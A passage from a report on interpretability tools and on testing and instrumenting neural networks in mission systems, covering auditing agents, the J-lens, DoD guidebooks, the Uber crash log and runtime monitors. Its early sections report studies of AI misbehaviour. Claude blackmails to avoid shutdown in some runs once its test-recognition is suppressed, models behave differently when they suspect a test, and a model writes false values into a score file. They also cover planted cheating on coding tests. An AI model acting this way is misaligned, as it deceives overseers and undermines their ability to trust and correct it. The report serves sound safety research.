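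One of the easier models was biased against AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because items about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. With an activation oracle it succeeded in 14. Both inspection tools therefore beat chat alone, but two of the black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 successes each.

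Some of the white-box failures came from how the agent used the evidence. One model faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder gave the agent a good clue, a feature for the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A more capable agent might get more out of the same tools.

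The planted faults may also be unrealistically easy to detect in a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas an accidental fault may be more spread out. The white-box tools lagged behind despite this possible advantage.

Tools that inspect a model's internals might be more useful on models that reveal less in conversation. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), another auditing agent looked for planted biases, and its success with black-box tools correlated at 0.79 with how often a model stated its bias.

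### Whether a model recognises a test

Developers also inspect their own models before release, and Anthropic reports some of the results in documents called system cards. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, a third-party summary called *White-Box Interpretability* lists dictionary items with names such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic's researchers used gradients, as in the approximation to activation patching, to identify which items had affected the model's behaviour.

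Much of this work concerns whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. A model may write in its reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, but it may also recognise a test without writing this down. Even when it does write it down, the transcript doesn't show how the model would have behaved if it hadn't thought it was being tested.

Anthropic weakened Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested and repeated its behavioural tests. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage reporting modest increases in some kinds of bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and limited effects elsewhere. The model may therefore be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Anthropic also offers a more reassuring explanation, that the model spots misuse partly by asking whether a request is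 a test, in which case it would ask this in real use too. Thezvi thinks it should not be very difficult to find out which explanation is right.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, gives a score for this kind of recognition. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect recognition of a test to a particular choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results:

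| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

The models' own statements also suggested an increase. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. The internal score is also said to show that the recognition influenced a choice. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, so a tester can't use the 43% to correct the other test results. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* had already listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed.

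### Reading words the model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to identify concepts that a model could put into words but hasn't. It takes an activation vector from the residual stream and lists the words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

To build the lens for one layer, they calculate how a slight change in the residual stream *h* at that layer would change the stream in the final layer, at the same token and every later one. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian. They average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts, so that what remains is the activation's general tendency to produce a word and not its role in one text:

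J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

W_U is the model's unembedding matrix, and "norm" rescales the vector as the model does before unembedding it. An older method, the logit lens, omits J and so assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. Suppose the first number in the final stream favours "spider" and the second favours "silk", but in a middle layer the reverse is true. The logit lens would read (0, 3) from the middle layer as "silk". If J swaps the two numbers, the J-lens turns (0, 3) into (3, 0) and correctly reads "spider".

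In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens at middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, the expected new answer ranked first 70% of the time after such swaps.

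A word that appears in the J-lens doesn't always influence what the model is doing. Given a passage in Spanish, the model had "Spanish" in its J-lens both when it answered questions about the passage and when it continued it. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised bad behaviour might likewise bypass the concepts the lens can read. The lens can also only read concepts that are single tokens, and its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers.

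### What the J-lens added to the transcripts

In one safety test, Claude reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down that day. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote that the scenario was a test. A tester reading these transcripts would have had reason to doubt the result, but no way to tell whether Claude would behave as well if it believed the emails were real.

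Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". Claude then called the scenario a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 (7%). In most of the other runs, it still reasoned that blackmail was wrong, so recognising the test was only part of why it had behaved well. This is their strongest example because it exposed a tendency that the ordinary test had missed.

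In another case, when Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about interpretability research, an auditor returned invented results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude's reply ignored them and described invented research progress instead. The reply alone doesn't show whether Claude overlooked the results, but the J-lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while Claude was reading them, which suggests that it treated them as an attempt to manipulate it.

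Sometimes the lens added much less. When Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score, it edited the file containing the score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values, but the transcript already showed the edit.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on the model from the 2025 exercise. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its replies, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", which give no hint of a hidden objective. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective, or when the researchers used the logit lens on the model with it. But the researchers knew which words to count because they knew the objective. An auditor who didn't know it would have had to notice those words among more ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat".

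The J-lens showed similar warning signs in a model that had learned to cheat at coding tasks. When a user asked for an ordinary program to check credit-card numbers, the lens showed "fake" and "secretly" as the model began to reply. Such words were already common after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before it practised coding tasks through reinforcement learning. They may therefore have reflected what the model had read about as well as what it would do, so a tester would still have to check its code.

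The term "global workspace" in the study's title comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, concludes that the results do not settle the question.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

A network may contain useful knowledge that people don't yet have. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from it that appeared to go beyond existing human knowledge of chess. They showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

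This tests whether players can use what they learned, rather than whether a label predicts an activation. It shows that some of AlphaZero's knowledge can be taught, but with only four players, it gives a poor idea of how much a typical expert would gain. Players can also learn from a chess program by studying its moves, so the improvement doesn't prove that looking inside the network was necessary, although doing so gave the researchers a way to choose which positions to teach.

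### Detectors, vehicles and robots

Networks in mission systems often find objects in camera images, drive vehicles or move robots. There is much less evidence about inspecting these networks. The exercises with planted faults described above all used language models.

InceptionV1 is the closest well-studied network to an object detector. Researchers have explained parts of it in detail, including its curve and car neurons. But InceptionV1 only labels a whole photograph, while a detector also locates each object, so an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

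Most recent work on robots concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls the study of their internals "significantly underexplored". *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that several well-known earlier projects in robot learning did not analyse internal representations. Driving models that turn images directly into steering have a similar task, but results for a robot arm can't establish how driving models work.

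In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) introduced what they call the first framework for interpreting and steering such models through their internal representations. They changed the behaviour of one model in simulation and another on a physical robot arm, without retraining either. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* cites work in which directions found inside a model controlled the robot's speed and height. Reading speed and height from activations tells a tester little new, because anyone can measure them from outside. But the method is easier to check because researchers can compare the internal readings with the robot's real movement, whereas they have no such independent measurement of whether a language model intends to deceive.

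Internal readings could be more informative about why a robot moved. If it picks up the right cup, it may have followed the instruction or merely reached for the most prominent object. A tester can investigate this from outside by changing the instruction and watching what the robot does. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), researchers used activation patching on two robot models to find where in the computation such changes take effect. They knew of no earlier study that had done this systematically.

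The same paper cites a study of five robot models that warns against transferring methods from language models unchanged. The robot models process a mixture of image, text and body-position tokens. Averaging the activations over all the tokens destroyed information the robot needed to act, even though the reconstruction scored well.

### How much of a large model anyone has explained

Researchers' estimates of how much of a model they can explain vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Gurnee and colleagues found that the concepts readable through the J-lens account for at most 10% of the variance in activations at any layer. Dictionaries and natural language autoencoders have accounted for 60% or more in Claude models, but reproducing the activations well doesn't explain how the model computed them or what it does with them next.

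A small share of the variance in a representation can also have a large effect on the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of an unstated intermediate step, such as a country, into a part readable through the J-lens and a remainder. The readable part usually held only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept's representation changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, compared with 28% when they swapped the remainder.

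Estimates for mechanisms are much lower. Even Lindsey and colleagues' successful graphs covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and Hilton estimates less than 0.01% for the leading models as a whole.

A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, reports that AI companies expect to need 5–10 years to reliably understand their models' internals. Its only source for that projection is a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

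## Why testers of mission software need to see internal states

Test and evaluation (T&E) is the formal process of establishing what a system can do, where it fails and whether it is fit for use. Armed forces want to field drones and vehicles that contain trained networks long before anyone can fully explain those networks, so testers have to judge these systems on the evidence available. Much of the evidence for conventional software comes from the program itself, and most of that evidence is missing for a trained network.

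### What conventional testing relies on

Suppose a vehicle's program contains this rule:

brake if distance < speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The braking rule comes from a written requirement that the vehicle must be able to stop before it reaches an obstacle. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 40 metres to stop, so testers can check the rule with one obstacle at 39 metres and another at 41. If the vehicle brakes too late, an engineer can print the variables named "distance", "speed" and "deceleration" to see which one is wrong. Testers also measure code coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that their tests have run. The two tests cover both of this rule's branches, braking and not braking.

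Now suppose a network trained on camera images decides when to brake. Testers can still write a requirement for the whole vehicle, but nobody can work out from it what a particular weight should be. The intermediate values have no names. The computer performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single image can run every line of code, and code coverage means little. Counting each neuron's zero and positive states as branches hardly helps, because a few images may put every neuron in each state at least once, while 100 neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of states.

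The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists two further problems. A network's output can change sharply when the input changes too little for a person to notice, so passing on two similar images is weak evidence that the network will pass on a third. Testers also often lack a "test oracle", a specification of the correct output for each input. Ordinary methods still work on the code around the network, such as checking that the program that prepares the data outputs it in the right format.

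Developers often use diagnostics while building a system and remove them before fielding it. An engineer investigating a later failure can still read the source code of conventional software, but with a neural network may have only the input and output, and only if somebody recorded them.

### Too many states to test

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, use anti-lock brakes as an example of automation that traditional testing handles well, because the brakes apply simple thresholds to an easily understood sensor. They wrote the paper at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation, for the Pentagon office in charge of developmental testing, which is done while a system is still being built. The paper presents their views, not official policy.

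Sparrow and colleagues argue that the traditional approach fails for systems that build a picture of their surroundings and plan their own actions. What such a system does depends on its inputs, memory, mission and available options. Even ten conditions with ten possible values each have 10 billion combinations, which would take over 300 years to test at one per second. Testing a sample would be enough if the frequency of each combination in use were known, but they think it is likely to be unknown. An enemy makes this worse by seeking out situations that the system handles badly.

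They conclude that counting successful missions can't establish that a system is dependable, and that testers need to know why it acts as it does. They divide the system's work into perceiving, reasoning and selecting an action, though they concede that the divisions aren't always clean. In one example, a radar system is supposed to alert a human operator to threats, but the operator keeps missing one type. The radar may not detect it, the software may misclassify it or decide that no alert is needed, the alert may be unsuitable, or the operator may overlook it. Each cause needs a different repair, but testers can't tell from a record of missed threats which one is responsible.

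Diagnosis also shows whether a repair is possible. The radar in the example measures motion, so if it misses fast targets, something is broken. If it confuses slow targets with leaves moving in the wind, raising its threshold will reduce the false alarms but cause it to miss more real targets. A stationary target may produce the same signal as its background, in which case no software change will help.

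To diagnose a fault in perception, testers need a readable form of the system's representation of its surroundings and a specification of what that representation should contain. They need the specification because a representation can be accurate but incomplete. For example, a vehicle may brake badly on ice because its designers gave it no way to represent temperature.

Most of this concerns information passed from one part of a system to the next. Sparrow and colleagues mention only briefly that some techniques can reverse-engineer a trained network's parameters in certain cases. Their argument against relying on mission results is stronger than their argument for looking inside. Reading a network's internal states does not reduce the number of situations the network may be used in, and a reading that is right in the tested situations may be wrong in others, as with the dictionary item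 for "living room" that did not respond to French. Internal evidence can make up for missing tests only if someone shows that it holds across many inputs, as researchers did when they proved the accuracy of small networks from their weights. Finding the cause of one failure is a more modest aim, and a record of that failure may be enough to do it.

### How many tests a low failure rate takes

Sparrow and colleagues give 1 in a million as a typical limit on the chance of a catastrophic failure in systems that contain explosives or similar materials, and say that testing can't feasibly demonstrate so low a rate. A short calculation shows why. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, its chance of passing *N* independent tests is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

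(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/N

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when *p* is small. A hundred tests without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is probably below 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, so the testers would need about 4.7 million tests.

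Three million one-minute tests would take nearly six years to run one after another, but a thousand simulators running at once could finish them in about two days. Making the tests independent and representative is harder. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so 3 million frames from a few dozen drives are not 3 million independent tests.

If the tests are unrepresentative, a vehicle can pass them all and still fail too often in use. Suppose a vehicle fails in 10% of encounters with someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road, and such encounters occur in 1 in a million tests but 1 in 10,000 situations where the vehicle is used. The vehicle fails 1 test in 10 million on average, so it has a 74% chance of passing all 3 million. In use, these encounters make it fail once in 100,000 situations, ten times as often as the limit allows.

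Retraining can make even a good test result obsolete. According to the Department of Defense's February guidebook, a network's performance changes every time developers retrain it, and they generally can't predict how or by how much. Strictly, the count then starts again from zero. Sparrow and colleagues also warn that machines with the same design and training may all fail in the same way, possibly at the same time.

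Armed forces field explosives without testing them millions of times, because the case for their safety also rests on analysis. Sparrow and colleagues recommend building the case for autonomous systems in the same way, from all the available evidence, including records kept during development. But a neural network gives analysts less to work with. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) notes that such components may have no underlying physical model that consistently predicts their outputs. A reliable account of how the network works could take the place of such a model, but nobody has one.

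### What the log of the Uber crash revealed

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Sparrow and colleagues published their paper before the investigation had finished and listed several possible explanations, all of which would have looked the same to someone watching from the roadside. The software might have misclassified the woman as something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or miscalculated her position. It might have predicted that she would be out of the way in time, or it might have detected the danger but left the response to the human driver because it raised so many false alarms.

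The vehicle had logged its classifications and predictions. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, sets them out:

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
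| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

The sensors had detected her in good time, but the software kept changing its classification of her. According to the NTSB's final report, whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and it generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow that lane. Over several seconds, it repeatedly discarded evidence that she was moving across the road.

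The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking by one second, to guard against false alarms, and not to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe. The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and the braking could build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. At 45 miles per hour, a car with these limits needs about 42 metres to stop. The recorded speeds put the car roughly 110 metres away when it first detected her, 50 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, and less than 25 metres away at 1.2 seconds.

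The log therefore gave evidence of faults in perception, prediction and the choice of action, and engineers could change each of these. The software reported no sensor or system failures on that trip, which ruled out a simple breakdown. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the object is reclassified. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that, by its own estimate, the new software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

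This is good evidence for recording what passes between the parts of a system, but it is not a success for mechanistic interpretability. Uber's engineers had defined the outputs "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" when they designed the software, so nobody had to decipher weights or activations. The log also doesn't show why the classification kept changing. A single network that turned camera images directly into steering and braking would have had no "bicycle" output to log. Its developers would have needed a probe or a concept bottleneck to get one, and then evidence that the reading was correct.

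Many of the NTSB's findings did not depend on the software's internal record. The operator had been watching a television show on her phone and would probably have had time to react if she had been paying attention. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking without fully replacing it, and cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The agency's recommendations concerned safety management and government oversight of testing.

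### What the guidebooks advise and which rules bind

The Department of Defense's two 2025 guidebooks advise testers, with reservations, to look inside the systems they test. The February guidebook, on systems that contain AI, uses "visibility" to mean access to information about how a model makes its decisions. It argues that a model may pass a few tests by luck, so people who have to rely on it need evidence that it decides for the right reasons.

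Testers can get much of this visibility without reading activations. LIME, one of the recommended methods, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of an input and fits a weighted sum to the results. The sum shows which pixels or words affected the output most, but LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The guidebook goes further in its section on runtime monitoring, which means measuring a system while it operates. It says developers can record a model's inputs, outputs and, in some cases, internal behaviour, and compares this with the data recorders in cars and airliners.

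The guidebook is inconsistent about keeping the instruments after fielding. It says that retaining them throughout a system's life "may be desirable", despite the extra weight, power and cooling they require. A few sentences later, it calls them "essential" for correcting a model whose performance deteriorates after deployment. A program manager who wanted to remove the instruments to save weight and a tester who wanted to keep them could therefore both cite the guidebook.

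The September guidebook, on autonomous systems, gives the example of a vehicle that has learned to stop whenever it sees a certain shade of red, whether or not there is a stop sign. It lists ten practices that can help with opaque components, including cognitive instrumentation, which means recording an autonomous system's internal perception, reasoning and choices. Developers should build the instruments into the system and collect data during both testing and operation to distinguish a coding error from a poor algorithm, inadequate training data or a faulty sensor.

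The same guidebook calls cognitive instrumentation an "emerging solution" and says that resources for it are lacking. It warns that the data may overwhelm testers and may still not make an AI component understandable, in which case testers will also need other methods of explanation. Recording 10,000 activations a second is an engineering task, but the recording is of little use to a tester until someone has established what the activations mean.

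Neither guidebook requires any of this. The February one describes itself as guidance that reflects the current consensus among testers and will probably need updating, and the September one states it is not a directive. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has more authority. It assigns responsibilities and provides procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which examines whether they are effective and suitable for their missions. It implements the policy in *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), and *DoD Manual 5000.96* (2024) does the same for software. All three took effect on 9 December 2024.

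A separate directive, number 3000.09, covers weapons. Sparrow and colleagues quote the version in force in 2018, which required a plan for realistic testing, including analysis of unexpected behaviour, before formal development of an autonomous weapon could begin. The weapon also had to be able to break off an engagement or ask a human for input if it could not finish in the intended time. The quoted passages specify what testers must establish, but not whether they must do so by examining the software's internal states.

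The department has continued to add rules, including manual 5000.103, which sets policy and procedures for cyber developmental testing of all its systems (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*).

Civil aviation rules require that a catastrophic failure in a large airliner be extremely improbable, which official guidance interprets as about one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/N rule, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Manufacturers have therefore long relied on redundancy, analysis and control over how engineers write the software to meet the requirement.

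Under DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, developers trace the code to written requirements, though a manufacturer may propose another way to comply with aviation rules. For the most critical programs, the standard also requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. Tracing code to requirements works only if someone wrote the code to meet them, and nobody writes a network's weights. Aviation's rules show how to argue for safety without exhaustive testing, but the rules for software can't be applied to networks unchanged.

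### Testing without interpreting the network

Testers may be able to do without explanations of a network if they test its behaviour more cleverly. To find out whether a vehicle stops for a shade of red, they can show it a red square and a stop sign in the wrong colour. When they don't know the correct output but do know how a change in the input should affect it, they can use metamorphic testing. For example, a network should still classify a truck as a truck when the photograph is slightly darker. Sparrow and colleagues also describe research that concentrates tests where small changes in the input greatly change the output, since problems are more likely there than in a random sample.

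If a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is tolerable and the conditions of use are well known, about 3,000 such tests may be enough. Evidence from language models also favours behavioural methods, since the best black-box tools found more of the planted faults than the white-box tools did. With behavioural methods, however, somebody has to think of testing the red square. An internal reading can suggest what to test. For example, researchers ran a probe meant to detect ChatGPT's writing on other text and noticed that it was responding to punctuation. They could then have confirmed the suspicion by changing the punctuation.

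Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has a stated property, can cover inputs that nobody has tried. For example, if "wheels" and "windows" are both between 0.9 and 1.1, the neuron that adds them and subtracts 1.5 gets a total between 0.3 and 0.7, so it fires for every pair of values in that range. This calculation uses the weights but does not depend on what "wheels" means, so a verifier can work with a network that no one understands.

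Verification becomes difficult as the network grows. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and a later neuron subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but a program that tracks only the ranges calculates that it could be anything from −0.2 to 0.2, and such errors build up from layer to layer. A more exact method splits the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU neuron is zero or positive, but every extra neuron can double the number of cases. The February guidebook cites a tool called Neurify, which in 2018 verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, has about 30 times as many. The guidebook also warns that most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their numbers. Someone also has to state the property precisely, as with the accuracy proofs for small networks, and nobody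 can do that for "detects every pedestrian".

Runtime assurance adds a simpler, trusted monitor that checks the system as it runs and takes over if the system approaches a limit. The braking rule at the start of this section could be the monitor for a car driven by a network, applying the brakes whenever an obstacle came within the stopping distance. Testers can examine the rule exhaustively even if they can't examine the network that way, and they can safely try more adventurous tests. According to the September guidebook, such a monitor can work with any algorithm that fits its interface, however complex.

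The Uber crash is evidence for this approach as much as for logging. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was a second layer of protection that did not depend on the self-driving software. The NTSB found that switching it off without fully replacing it had increased the risk, and that making it available again after the crash reduced it. A monitor of this kind can work without anyone knowing why the classification kept changing.

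But it does need its own reliable information. A monitor that had received its list of obstacles from Uber's software would have worked from the same mistaken predictions. It also needs a rule for when to intervene, and the guidebook calls defining the boundary of safe operation a significant challenge when many quantities are involved. If the boundary is too cautious, the car will keep braking for harmless objects such as plastic bags. Concern about false alarms led Uber to delay emergency braking. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, also have no safe state to fall back on, because they can't stop as a car usually can.

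Testers have the strongest reason to read internal states when a failure breaks no limit that a monitor could check. Suppose a surveillance drone reports a bus as a missile launcher while its speed, height and position are all correct, and the report looks like any other. If the drone had also recorded an estimate for "launch tubes", an analyst could compare that estimate with the image and might see that the drone had mistaken luggage on the roof for tubes. Before relying on the estimate, the analyst would need evidence that it measures launch tubes and that the drone's classification depends on it.

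## How to instrument a deployed network

To record an estimate for "launch tubes", the drone's developers have to copy activations out of the network while it runs, turn them into a score, and store or transmit the score. If they want the score to raise an alarm, they also have to set a threshold. Under the procedure for cognitive instrumentation in the Department of Defense's September guidebook, developers display the recorded data in a way that highlights problems such as uncertainty. Testers then change the scenario or the surroundings and watch how the system responds. If the score for launch tubes stayed high after they removed the tubes, it would be measuring something else.

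The procedure leaves open which activations to copy and how to make them readable.

### Choosing the layers

Developers can copy a layer's output, called its activations, with a "hook", a piece of code that runs whenever the layer does. Finding the best layers to hook takes trial and error. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) attached hooks to three parts of CenterPoint, a network that finds road users in LiDAR scans, which measure distance with laser pulses. It then trained a monitor to tell from the activations when CenterPoint had missed a road user.

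| Parts tapped | AUC |
|---|---|
| Early block | 0.661 |
| Middle block | 0.694 |
| Late stage | 0.637 |
| Early and middle | 0.704 |
| All three | 0.692 |

Adding the late stage made the monitor slightly worse. Yatbaz and colleagues compared these options on their test data, so the best figure may slightly overstate the monitor's performance.

A different choice of layers may work better for language models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that a probe reading every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let fewer harmful requests through than probes reading only some layers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, probed a single layer in the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

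### Scores for concepts and for unfamiliar inputs

Developers can use a probe or a concept bottleneck to get a score for a concept they can name and label. If they can't list everything that might go wrong, they can instead measure how far the activations are from those the network produced on familiar inputs.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, did this for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They ran the network on its training images, kept the activations from its correct detections, divided them into groups, and drew a box around each group. If one group's first activation ranges from 2 to 3 and its second from 1 to 2, a new detection with activations (2.8, 1.2) falls inside that group's box and passes. A detection with (2.8, 4) falls outside, so the monitor flags it unless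 another box contains it. The grouping matters because a single box around two distant groups would also accept everything between them.

An unusual reading can have several causes. Dario and colleagues distinguish between an aircraft outside its approved approach path, an image unlike those used in training, and an error by the network. They check the approach path from the aircraft's position and angle, and the image from properties such as brightness. They use the activation boxes to look for errors by the network. An odd activation might come from a strange image or from a misreading of an ordinary one. A network can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on some familiar ones.

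An input can resemble the training data and still fall outside the conditions approved for the system. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images in their landing dataset and found that only about 64% met the conditions they had set. A monitor fitted to all the images would have accepted many from outside those conditions.

Yatbaz and colleagues predicted CenterPoint's misses less accurately when they measured only how unfamiliar a scan was. Each scan's distance from the 50 most similar scans on which CenterPoint had missed nothing predicted misses with an AUC of 0.617. A monitor trained on labelled misses, using the early and middle blocks, scored 0.686 from a single scan and 0.704 from four in a row.

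### What a recording costs

Consider a language model with 32 layers, each of which outputs 4,096 activations per token. At two bytes per activation, one token produces

32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes

The table shows how much data recording this produces, compared with recording one layer or only the scores from twenty probes, at 50 tokens a second and four bytes per number.

| Recording | Per token | Per second | Per hour |
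|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 layers | 262,144 bytes | 13.1 MB | 47 GB |
| One layer | 8,192 bytes | 0.41 MB | 1.5 GB |
| Twenty probe scores | 80 bytes | 4 kB | 14 MB |

The figures for whole layers leave out the neurons inside the MLP layers, which would typically add four times as much. They also leave out the tokens that the model reads, and a 10,000-token document would add 2.6 GB.

Recording the scores takes very little storage, but they cover only twenty concepts, so an investigator who later wants to check another will find nothing about it in the record. One compromise is to keep the last 30 seconds of activations in memory, about 393 MB, and save them only when an alarm goes off. This still loses the activations from any failure that raises no alarm.

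Developers can also store the inputs and run the network again later. The same inputs and weights produce the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, so analysts can recover any activation. For a language model, they need only the tokens it read and wrote, which take up about 200 bytes a second at this speed. Camera images take up far more space, and developers have to save exactly what the network received, because compressing an image may alter the activations. They also have to keep every version of the weights they have deployed. Rerunning the network helps with investigations, but developers have to compute the scores for an alarm while the system is operating.

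### Recorder, radio link or data port

The Department of Defense's February guidebook describes three ways to give people access to the data. The system can store the data for later retrieval, as an airliner's flight recorder does. It can transmit the data while operating. It can also make the data available only to testers with the right equipment, as a car does through its diagnostic port. The guidebook notes that designers of cars and aircraft set aside space, weight and power for these instruments because they consider the data worth it.

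Whether to store the record or transmit it depends partly on whether the system will come back. If a drone is lost, its stored record is lost too, and an enemy who finds the drone may be able to use the record. Transmitting all 32 layers in the example would take about 105 megabits a second, while transmitting the twenty scores would take only 32 kilobits a second. But even a small transmission may reveal the drone's position, and the enemy may jam the signal.

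Recordings of activations need as much protection as the inputs that produced them. Natural language autoencoders, for example, can reconstruct the theme of a text from its activations, so deleting the text does not make the recording harmless.

The February guidebook also cites UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, which calls for feedback from the field about unforeseen events. The guidebook argues that engineers can use such feedback to diagnose a failure only if it includes the system's state at the time, which requires runtime monitoring. In practice, each record also needs an accurate timestamp and the network's version, or nobody will be able to match it to the event.

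### Setting the alarm

Rare events make it hard to set a useful alarm. Suppose an event occurs once in 10,000 cases, and a detector catches 99% of events but wrongly flags 1% of the other cases. A million cases contain 100 events. The detector catches 99 of them and raises 9,999 false alarms:

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

Only about 1 alarm in 100 is right. At one case per second, the operator gets 36 false alarms an hour and will probably start ignoring them.

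For half the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 ordinary cases. By the 3/N rule, showing that its false-alarm rate is that low takes about 30,000 independent ordinary cases with no false alarms.

A second detector can check the first one's alarms. If it has the same error rates but errs independently, it confirms 98 of the 99 real events and only 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so about half the remaining alarms are correct. The second detector doesn't help if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

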